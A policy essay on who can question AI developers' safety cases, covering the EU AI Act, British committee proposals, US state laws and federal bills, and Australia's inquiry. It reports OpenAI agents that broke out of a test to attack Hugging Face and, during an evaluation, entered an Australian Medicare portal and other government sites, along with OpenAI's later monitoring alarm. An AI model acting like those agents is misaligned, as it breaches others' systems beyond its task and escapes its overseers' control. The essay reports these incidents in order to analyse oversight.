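Outsiders have so far sued over other things. Protect Democracy's lawsuit seeks the rules of the review, so winning would not let the group question a developer or reopen a clearance. Nagle (2026) reports in *Just the Docs* that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court in November. They asked the court to stop the companies from developing and releasing new models, arguing that the risks make them a public nuisance, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI*. If the case goes ahead, the nonprofits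 could demand documents and question witnesses under oath, which no outsider could do in the government's reviews. Meanwhile, the companies can keep releasing models unless the judge orders them to stop.

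## The EU AI Act and the British proposals of November 2026

No statute obliged OpenAI to answer American officials in the summer of 2026, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission (the EU's executive) demand information from AI developers and fine them for false answers. Some outsiders can prompt the Commission to ask a question, but they can't compel a developer to answer them directly. Britain has no comparable law, but a committee of MPs recommended one in November 2026.

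### Release without approval in the EU

Companies don't need the EU's approval to release a general-purpose AI model, and no one has to agree beforehand that their safety measures are sufficient. The AI Act's heaviest duties for these models apply to developers of those with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. Under Article 55 it must test the model, including by deliberately attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

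In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how a developer can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies.

Signatories must write a Safety and Security Model Report, which comes close to a safety case, for each model with systemic risk. In it, the company documents its risk assessment and safeguards and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also give the conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, which Google DeepMind's safety case had left vague. The company has to include any reports by outside evaluators or explain why there are none.

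The timing is less helpful to anyone who wants to question the argument. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market. In some cases a company can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 working days later, so officials may first read the full argument when the public is already using the model. Other people get at most a summary, which the Code calls for only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

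### Who can ask under the AI Act

| Who | What they can do | Must the developer respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, through the AI Office | Demand documents and information (Article 91) and test the model (Article 92) | Yes |
| Scientific panel | Send an alert about a model (Article 90) or ask the Commission to request information (Article 91) | Only if the Commission acts |
| National authorities | Request technical documentation (Article 53) or ask the Commission to use its powers (Article 88) | Yes, for the documentation |
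| Companies that build on the model | Complain about a breach (Article 89) | Only if the Commission acts |
| Anyone else | Complain to a national authority (Article 85) | Only if the Commission acts |

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. It can cover the documents the Act requires and anything else the Commission needs to judge whether the developer complies. The AI Office can talk to the developer informally before a request is sent. The developer's lawyers can write the reply, but the developer remains responsible if it is incomplete or misleading. Nothing limits the Commission to one request, so it can follow up a vague answer.

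Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to answer or gives a false, incomplete or misleading answer. The maximum is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. A company with a very damaging secret might prefer to pay the fine, and the AI Act doesn't provide for daily penalties that mount up until it answers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for large online platforms.

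Refusing to answer also gives the AI Office a reason to run its own tests on the model. Article 92 allows such tests when the developer has supplied insufficient information or when the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and demand access to the model through its usual interface or by other means, including its source code. A developer that refuses access faces the same maximum fine. If the tests raise a serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Under Article 93 it can also restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn.

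These experts come from outside the Commission but work on its behalf. A university biologist who has found a flaw in a company's pathogen tests can investigate it using the company's model only if the Commission appoints her and the flaw falls within her assignment.

The scientific panel has more independence. Its members are experts with no ties to AI developers, and it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Unlike an FDA advisory committee, it doesn't have to wait for officials to ask its opinion. But the alert has to set out facts and reasons, and the Commission then decides whether to use its powers.

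### Complaints from outsiders

Article 89 gives "downstream providers", companies that build an AI model into their own systems, a right to complain. A complaint must describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and explain why the complainant thinks the developer has broken them. The NRC similarly requires a specific, supported contention, but meeting the Article 89 test doesn't entitle the complainant to a hearing. The AI Act also sets no deadline for a reply. In EU competition cases, by contrast, the Commission must tell a formal complainant why it intends to reject the complaint and give the complainant a chance to respond.

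Downstream providers are well placed to notice when a model behaves differently in a real product than in its developer's tests, but they depend on the developer for the model, so they may hesitate to complain. A rival developer could qualify as a downstream provider if it sells a product built on the model, but a hospital that only uses the product would not, nor would the biosecurity charity.

The charity could complain to a national market surveillance authority, which polices AI products in one member state, because Article 85 lets anyone do so. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, but the authority may ask it to step in where the authority's own work requires this. Both bodies would therefore have to support the charity's question before it reached the developer. Writing to a member of the scientific panel might be quicker, though the member would have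 no duty to reply.

### The developer's protections

Under Article 78, officials and the experts they appoint must protect trade secrets and source code, and authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary. Article 94 applies protections from EU product law, which require the Commission to give reasons for a decision against a developer, tell it how to appeal and normally allow it at least ten working days to respond before it decides. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must also share its preliminary findings.

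A regime that lets officials demand source code needs these guarantees, but the Act gives outsiders no equivalent. A charity that raised the original doubt has no right to see the developer's answer or comment on it. If the Commission accepted a weak answer and the charity challenged that decision in the EU's courts, it would normally have to show that the decision concerned it directly and individually. The courts have read this test so narrowly that few campaign groups pass it.

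The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first binding requests for information that month. No reply is known to be public, and the Act doesn't require the Commission to publish one. A journalist could request the replies under the EU's rules on access to documents, but those rules have exceptions for commercial interests and investigations. It is too early to tell whether the threat of a fine produces better answers than the commercial pressure that worked on OpenAI.

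### Britain's reliance on goodwill

Britain has a well-regarded government body for testing AI models, the AI Security Institute, but no law requires companies to submit models to it. The government founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British budget. The British institute's larger budget may let it ask better technical questions than most regulators, but developers can decline to answer them.

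At the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models for testing. By May 2024, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee were concerned that the institute had been unable to test some models, and wanted the next government to name companies that refused. Cooperation seems to have improved since. In May 2026 the government told the Commons that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief. "Engaged" could mean weeks of testing or a few meetings.

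The July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, renewed the doubts. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, sent the AI minister a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a new law in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports the committee's finding that British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block dangerous ones.

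The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also noted in its November report that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The institute can then only try to persuade the company, as METR had to with Anthropic.

### MPs question the companies

Parliament can question developers in public, and the Business committee did so on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), MPs immediately put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Officials and the institute's staff appeared last.

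This order of witnesses is a good one because someone who knows the company from the inside raises the doubt, and the company has to respond the same day. However, at least two of the companies' witnesses were heads of regional policy, not the people who run the tests. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI cited the company's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which he said "didn't refuse enough", as evidence that it took safety seriously.

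A safety engineer would want to know how often the model refused, how often it should have refused, and who chose that level. OpenAI presumably has those figures. The presiding officer in an approval proceeding could order OpenAI to produce them before ruling on the next model, but the MPs had no application to rule on.

### What the committee recommended

In *Guardrails for growth*, which it published on 18 November, the Business committee asks for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, and a new regulator separate from the institute. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the recommendations, which include four that bear on safety cases:

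- Model access. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access.
- Independent verification. Developers would have to substantiate their safety claims, and the regulator could require someone independent to check them.
- Evidence before release. High-risk systems would need a safety assessment, with independent scrutiny, before deployment. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new one.
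- Powers to stop. The regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control.

The committee's plan would go further than the AI Act in one important respect, because the regulator could act on the evidence before a model's public release. But it might not amount to an approval proceeding. If developers only had to submit an assessment, an understaffed regulator could let a model through by doing nothing. If they also had to wait for a decision, the regulator would need to examine every high-risk system. Parliament would have to choose between these two requirements in the bill.

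The committee also wants ministers, not companies, to decide how much risk is acceptable. MPs had heard that developers use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. The institute would advise on the evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. There is a democratic case for this, since the limits affect people who never agreed to the risk. But it would be difficult for ministers to set them. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are.

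A national threshold would stop companies from choosing a convenient one, but a regulator might then refuse to hear outsiders' questions about the threshold itself, as British planning examiners can with national policy. In that case, people would need a chance to question the threshold when ministers set it.

### Whether outsiders would get a role

The proposals would give independent evaluators a role, but the Society for Computers & Law's account mentions no right for rival firms, campaign groups, foreign governments or ordinary users to question a developer. It also leaves open who would appoint and pay the evaluators. If developers chose them, the evaluators would have a reason to avoid awkward questions. Evaluators chosen by the regulator would resemble the experts the Commission can appoint under Article 92.

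The nearest thing to a right to question safety cases is the committee's view that companies, the public and Parliament should know who sets the limits, on what evidence and "with what right of challenge". This would entitle people to know what right of challenge exists, but there might be none. The phrase could also refer mainly to a developer's right to appeal against the regulator. A bill could make the provision much more useful by specifying who may challenge a safety claim, when, and whether the developer has to reply.

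Some of the other recommendations would help outsiders indirectly. Protected channels for whistleblowers would help the regulator ask better questions. Clearer liability would let injured people sue and seek documents, though only after the harm. According to ITPro, the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single oversight body to be the central contact for people with concerns about AI. The biosecurity charity could send its doubts there, but that alone wouldn't oblige a developer to resolve them.

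### The government's response so far

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of other Commons committees. He wants human control of AI at every level, openness from developers about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. On verification, he said that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks, and that these experts might be embedded in the laboratories. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business committee and questioned Burnham at the session, published a transcript as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

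Byrne welcomed the principles and said they echoed his committee's report. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence, and asked whether the companies would accept such principles. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there thought governments needed to intervene.

The accompanying statement, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, asks companies to be transparent and offers the institute's help with independent evaluation, but both are voluntary. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and wants to use his principles in talks on an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

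None of this is a formal reply to the Business committee. Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee's report, so a reply is due in mid-January 2027, and none was known by early December. The reply should show whether ministers accept the case for a regulator that can compel answers. If they choose embedded experts instead, they will have to settle the problem Byrne raised, because experts inside a laboratory can ask almost anything, but the public will learn the answers only if the company can't delete them.

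## US state laws and bills in Congress on outside evaluators

Burnham's idea of placing independent experts inside AI companies resembles proposals by American legislators. In most of these proposals, an outside evaluator gets access to the developer's staff and records, asks questions that the public can't, and reports to officials. The public gets a summary or a redacted report. Supporters see the evaluator as a stand-in for the people a model could harm, but the developer usually chooses and pays the evaluator.

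### The state laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments that describes any role outside evaluators played. The law does not require them to use outside evaluators. A state emergency office receives reports of serious incidents. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

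The law also requires developers to give people a way to contact them. The biosecurity charity could use this to ask how long testers spent trying to get help with a pathogen, but the company wouldn't have to reply. If it did, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This makes a voluntary answer more trustworthy, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to advise against replying.

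Under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers, which must report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements, but the act gives residents no right to have their questions answered.

Illinois and California both passed laws on auditing in 2026. The Illinois law, SB 315, requires annual compliance audits by an independent auditor from 2028, according to *United States*, a summary by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. The auditor asks the questions, and state officials presumably enforce the audit requirement. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs a stronger network of evaluators to check what companies disclose.

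A compliance audit tests whether the developer kept its own promises. If a company's framework requires testers to spend 100 hours checking whether a model can help with pathogens, the auditor can find out whether they did, but the audit doesn't cover whether 100 hours is enough. The developer could therefore get a perfect result without resolving the charity's main worry.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House with four colleagues in July 2026. It would require large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit like the one in Illinois. The largest of them, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department.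 It would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, including for models used only internally.

The evaluator could require the developer to provide unredacted records and access to staff, and the developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing. METR had no such powers when it reviewed Anthropic's reports. At least every six months, the evaluator would send a report simultaneously to the developer and the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security. The developer would then have 14 days to explain in writing how it would fix any problems, and the evaluator would have seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough.

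However, the assessments wouldn't have to come before a release. A developer could launch a new model the week after an assessment, provided that it published its own report by launch day. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after a major change, but the developer could launch without waiting for it. The bill penalizes developers for refusing access or misreporting, but not for a bad assessment. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model only by finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A conclusion like METR's in May, that Anthropic's evidence did not support its claim, would embarrass the company but wouldn't be grounds for stopping a model.

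Outsiders would have several minor roles:

- They could comment on the department's draft rules, for example on who may become an evaluator. Existing law would also let them petition for a rule change. Neither would let them question a particular model.
- They could report serious incidents in confidence. Officials would have to review developers' incident reports, but would only be allowed to review the public's.
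- People whom a model injured could sue its evaluator, but only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". In all other cases the evaluator would be immune from suits over a catastrophe.

Only the developer could have a hearing, which it could request after an emergency suspension. The department would then have to share the information it relied on and prove that the suspension was justified. A campaign group that thought a company had redacted too much from its public report would have to persuade federal officials or a participating state attorney general to ask for a review. The group couldn't request the full version under the Freedom of Information Act, because the bill exempts these reports.

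State attorneys general would be outsiders' most useful allies under the bill. Those who opted in would receive the evaluators' reports. An attorney general answers to voters and could take up a charity's doubts, but could sue a developer only for breaking the bill's requirements.

The bill would also limit state laws. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targets. States could no longer impose new duties on developers to disclose their catastrophic-risk testing to "any State, member of the public, or other person", or make release depend on the state's approval. No state could therefore give its residents a right to question a developer about those tests. The bill would probably also displace SB 53's broader rule against misleading statements. The federal version covers only knowing misstatements in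 a developer's published report on a model, so it wouldn't cover a misleading letter to the charity.

Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes audits of frontier AI, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but still wanted changes (statement carried by Capitol Releases). Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. This is a serious omission because the system relies on asking good questions, and employees often know best which ones to ask.

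*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Trahan was revising the bill in November. Her revision would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so a state could add a questioning right. It would also require disclosure and audits of AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The same month, three other House members released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, but the details that decide who may question a developer won't be known until there is a full text. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain with a Republican president.

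### Other federal proposals

Other proposals differ mainly over who could stop a release. OpenAI set out its plan in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic gave members of Congress a private draft bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). MeriTalk reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act in November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes Jayapal's plan for federal charters.

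| Proposal | Who tests the model | Who can stop a release | Opening for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, before release | Nobody | Reading the findings and the developer's response |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, if the department asks | None described |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, before release | NSA, until its deadline passes | None described |
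| Jayapal's charter plan | Government laboratories, before release | Federal officials | Certified nonprofits could test systems in use |

OpenAI argues that democratic governments should decide the rules for frontier AI, but its plan leaves each release decision to the developer. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In an Institute for Security and Technology commentary that shares the plan's title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) points out that the strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's staffing. She also notes that the plan doesn't provide for public comment when officials change the rules, or for anyone to rule on disputed redactions. The most useful part for outsiders is that the developer would have to publish how it responded to CAISI's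 findings, including any serious warning it ignored.

Anthropic appears to have narrowed its position. According to Khan, in June it proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed testing. Under the later draft bill, the government could halt a model only if it posed a near-term risk of a disaster with over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or with losses above $1 billion. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

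The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington of this. Outsiders could ask the judge to let them join the case or file a brief, although the judge could refuse and seal the sensitive evidence. But the department would bring a case only if it already believed the model was dangerous, so the judge would never hear a doubt that officials had dismissed.

The American AI Security Act comes closer to an approval proceeding. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, could extend the review by another 30, and developers would generally have to adopt its recommendations before release. The review would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so it would include the biosecurity charity's subject. But MeriTalk's account doesn't indicate that the charity could submit questions.

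Jayapal's plan would give outsiders the most power to scrutinize developers. High-risk systems would need federal approval, and a certified charity could test a model directly rather than relying on the developer's description, but only after people had started using it. Each company would also have a public-interest advocate on its board. A director can question executives at every meeting, but normally owes duties to the company and can't publish what executives say. The plan is not yet a bill, and it doesn't define "AI company".

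### The legal limits on approval

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how companies might challenge an approval system in court and concludes that Congress could probably create a lawful one. Congress would have to act first, because courts expect it to clearly authorise agencies to decide questions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher worry more about speed than legal challenges, since agencies can take years to write rules while models change within months.

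The bigger obstacle for outsiders is *Vermont Yankee*, under which a right to question safety cases would have to come from the statute or the agency's own rules, not from the courts. Constitutional due process wouldn't supply one either. It can protect a company that is legally entitled to a licence, but usually not people affected indirectly. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no constitutional right to a hearing before officials withdrew the home's certification, even though they might have to move.

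Trade secrets are a smaller obstacle to outside review than companies sometimes suggest. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising to keep them confidential, but not if the company submitted them knowing that officials might disclose them. An AI law could therefore give developers advance notice that named outsiders would see their evidence under a protective order.

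The outcome of the free speech arguments is harder to predict. Requiring approval before release looks like a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before anyone has heard it, and courts are very suspicious of these. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. They draw on a 1990s case in which the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to export his encryption program. A district court treated the program's source code as speech because people use it to communicate ideas. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals court did not extend this reasoning to object code, which only machines read, and the case left no binding precedent. Weights are more like object code, since people don't read them to learn what someone thinks.

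Even if the First Amendment covers models, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept an approval system with proper procedures. They expect much more resistance to classifying AI research, as governments already do with some nuclear research under the Atomic Energy Act. Academic research has strong protection, and to block a paper the government would have to show that publishing it posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A law could therefore restrict a model's release more easily than the publication of the methods behind it.

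The required procedures could limit how much outsiders can question a safety case. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a short fixed time limit and quick access to a judge, and put the burden of proof on the censor. Open-ended questioning wouldn't fit within such a limit, and a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer instead of the government. Anthropic's draft bill, which requires officials to go to court, fits *Freedman* much better than an NRC-style licence would. The government could reply that the Court later exempted permit systems that ignore the content of speech from these requirements, and that a test of whether a model can break into a power grid has nothing to do with its opinions. No court has ruled on that argument for AI models.

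Companies might also object that a duty to answer forces them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Courts are more tolerant of rules that make companies state plain facts about their products. A requirement to say how many hours testers spent would probably be easier to defend than a requirement to declare a risk acceptable.

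### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Letting evaluators stand in for the public has strong practical advantages. A good evaluator sees the unredacted records, understands them and can ask again when an answer is vague. Rival firms can't use the process to delay a competitor, and leaks are less likely than if dozens of groups had access. Few residents or charities could question a developer as well, even with the same documents.

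Developers would pay their evaluators, which is a weakness because an evaluator will usually want to be hired again. The FRONTIER Act tries to counter this by requiring evaluators to hold a licence and show that they are independent of the AI industry. An evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a proper fix. This gives evaluators a reason to put their doubts in writing. Congress's Government Accountability Office would also report every year on whether evaluators were independent in practice. But developers would still choose their evaluators, and could prefer those known to be lenient.

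There is good evidence that changing who chooses and pays auditors can help. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limits, and the factories went on to cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement. A smoke reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model could hide its goals.

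Governments could also do the evaluating themselves. Khan suggests that with only about five leading laboratories, a government evaluator might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government has to start evaluations because no private market for them exists yet, and could gradually hand them over to approved firms. Gottheimer adds that private testers lack the necessary security clearances. But officials have interests too, as critics of the secret reviews of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 pointed out. As a reasonable compromise, officials could assign private evaluators and pay them from a fee on all developers, so that neither the company nor the White House controlled the findings. This would require enough qualified evaluators.

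Under the FRONTIER Act, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing these is partly technical, but it also means deciding how much danger some people should accept for benefits that may go mostly to others. Independence would not make an evaluator representative of the people at risk or give it special authority to decide this, and the bill doesn't require it to consult any of them.

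Congress could narrow this gap without giving outsiders a full hearing by requiring evaluators to accept written questions from the public, put the good ones to the developer, and publish the answers with any redactions explained. The charity could then put its question through an evaluator with full access, much as a party before the NRC submits its questions to the judges. Evaluators would need a way to sort useful questions from repetitive or hostile ones, and the charity would need somewhere to complain if an evaluator ignored a good one.

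## Australia's questioning of OpenAI and proposals for AI treaties

The American bills would send evaluators' reports to American officials. A foreign government harmed by a model would have to question the developer on its own, as Australia did in October 2026, three and a half months after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website. Several proposals for international agreements would involve states earlier, but most would leave the questioning to a few powerful states or a new international body.

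### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model without the usual safeguards of its public models. It had assigned an agent that ran on this model to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some files not meant for the public. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

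OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament in November at a senator's request.

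OpenAI therefore caused most of the delay, but its email also sat for a time in a government inbox. Australia had no independent way to learn of the breach. At the hearing, OpenAI's witness agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not sent the email.

### What the committee asked

Parliament had set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August to study AI's effects on security, the economy, copyright and other areas. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026), in *From patchwork to playbook*, describe it as an opposition initiative that the government agreed to support. OpenAI had recorded the breach eight days before the committee was set up, but the public did not learn of it until after written submissions closed on 14 September. A petition on the site of GetUp, an Australian campaign group, complained that the deadline left only 16 working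 days for a long list of subjects, and that only one committee member was an independent.

The committee questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Kwon began with an apology.

Members asked why the company had taken so long to speak to those affected. Kwon answered that it had wanted more facts first, but now thought it better to warn people with partial information. Members also asked why it had not gone straight to ministers. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical people to tell.

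Kwon also said that OpenAI's agents had accessed data within at least five federal and state government websites in Australia, and that the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching its records for others. Kwon said the company knew of no more Australian cases.

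Kwon's most important safety claim was that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, with an alarm that went off if one used the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this had let the company warn the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours. This is encouraging, but one success doesn't show how many intrusions the alarm misses. Someone with a right to question OpenAI could have asked how the alarm had performed in deliberate tests, and who had allowed a model without the usual safeguards to reach live websites.

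Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts without finding a similar case in Australia. The committee could not check this on the day. It would have needed someone with access to the transcripts, or at least an account of how Anthropic had searched them.

### The limits of the committee's power

Australian parliamentary committees can generally summon witnesses and documents within the country, and Parliament can punish witnesses who knowingly mislead them. They have little power to compel someone in San Francisco, so Altman could stay away. The committee was not deciding whether to approve a release, and neither were the British MPs who questioned OpenAI a week later.

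Australia did have some commercial leverage. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted changes to its copyright law, and said these changes would encourage them to train models and invest in data centres there. This may help explain why OpenAI flew in a senior executive. A poorer country with no data centres to offer would probably have received only an email and perhaps a briefing.

The documents that did most to establish the dates came from the Australian government, not from OpenAI. A senator could press a minister to hand over the government's correspondence, but it contains only what OpenAI chose to tell Australia. It does not include the company's own discussions between 12 August and 10 September, which would show who decided to wait.

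In September the government ordered a rapid review, which the Prime Minister's department ran with several other bodies, including Services Australia, whose portal the agent had entered. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese released the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but the government did not release the findings or the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). There may be security reasons for withholding parts of the report, but outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers asked OpenAI harder questions than the committee did, or how they judged Services Australia, which helped write the report.

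### Australia's plans for the next developer

The committee had already sent Albanese a letter with early advice on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies, and early access to new models for security agencies as a condition of training in Australia, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports. The government was accused of vetting the letter, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

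The condition on training would give Australia influence over companies that want to train models there. It would not have helped with the Medicare portal, because OpenAI does not need Australia's permission to test a model in the United States.

CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the government will require companies to report rogue models immediately and open their models to evaluation. The review's recommendations only ask officials to consider mandatory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that they set no rule or start date. The firmer commitments are part of a separate plan for Australian AI Standards, which a new safety regulator would enforce. The government expects to legislate in 2027.

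The committee's final report, published by 24 November, explains how evaluation might work for a company that trains abroad. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a laboratory, and suggests that overseas companies could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australians could then raise doubts with an evaluator in California or London. Governments have yet to agree on whether the evaluator would have to pursue those doubts and whether Australia would see the answers.

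The committee also recommended that regulators should not be able to use information from compulsory reports to penalise the company that supplied it, though they could still investigate independently. A developer is more likely to report fully if the report can't be used to fine it, but the most candid answers may then have the least effect. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome compulsory reporting, which is easier for a company to accept than a duty to satisfy a foreign government before starting a test.

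The breach happened during an evaluation, before the model's release, so a right to question OpenAI only about its release plans would have come too late for Australia. A right to question a safety case "before approval" would also have needed to cover the tests, including what would stop an agent from treating a foreign government's website as part of its task.

### Proposals to involve states earlier

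The international proposal closest to an ordinary safety-case regime comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In their Venice statement of September 2024, the scientists proposed that developers make a "high-confidence safety case" before deploying models above certain capability thresholds, and that independent auditors check it. National authorities would do most of the supervising. The scientists also called for research into methods that would let states verify claims by developers, and possibly by other states.

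Verification would help Australia, but it would not give Australia a right to question safety cases. If an American authority accepted OpenAI's safety case, the statement would give Australia no procedure for contesting it and no tribunal to hear the dispute. These omissions are unsurprising in a short declaration by scientists, and governments could add both a procedure and a tribunal in a treaty.

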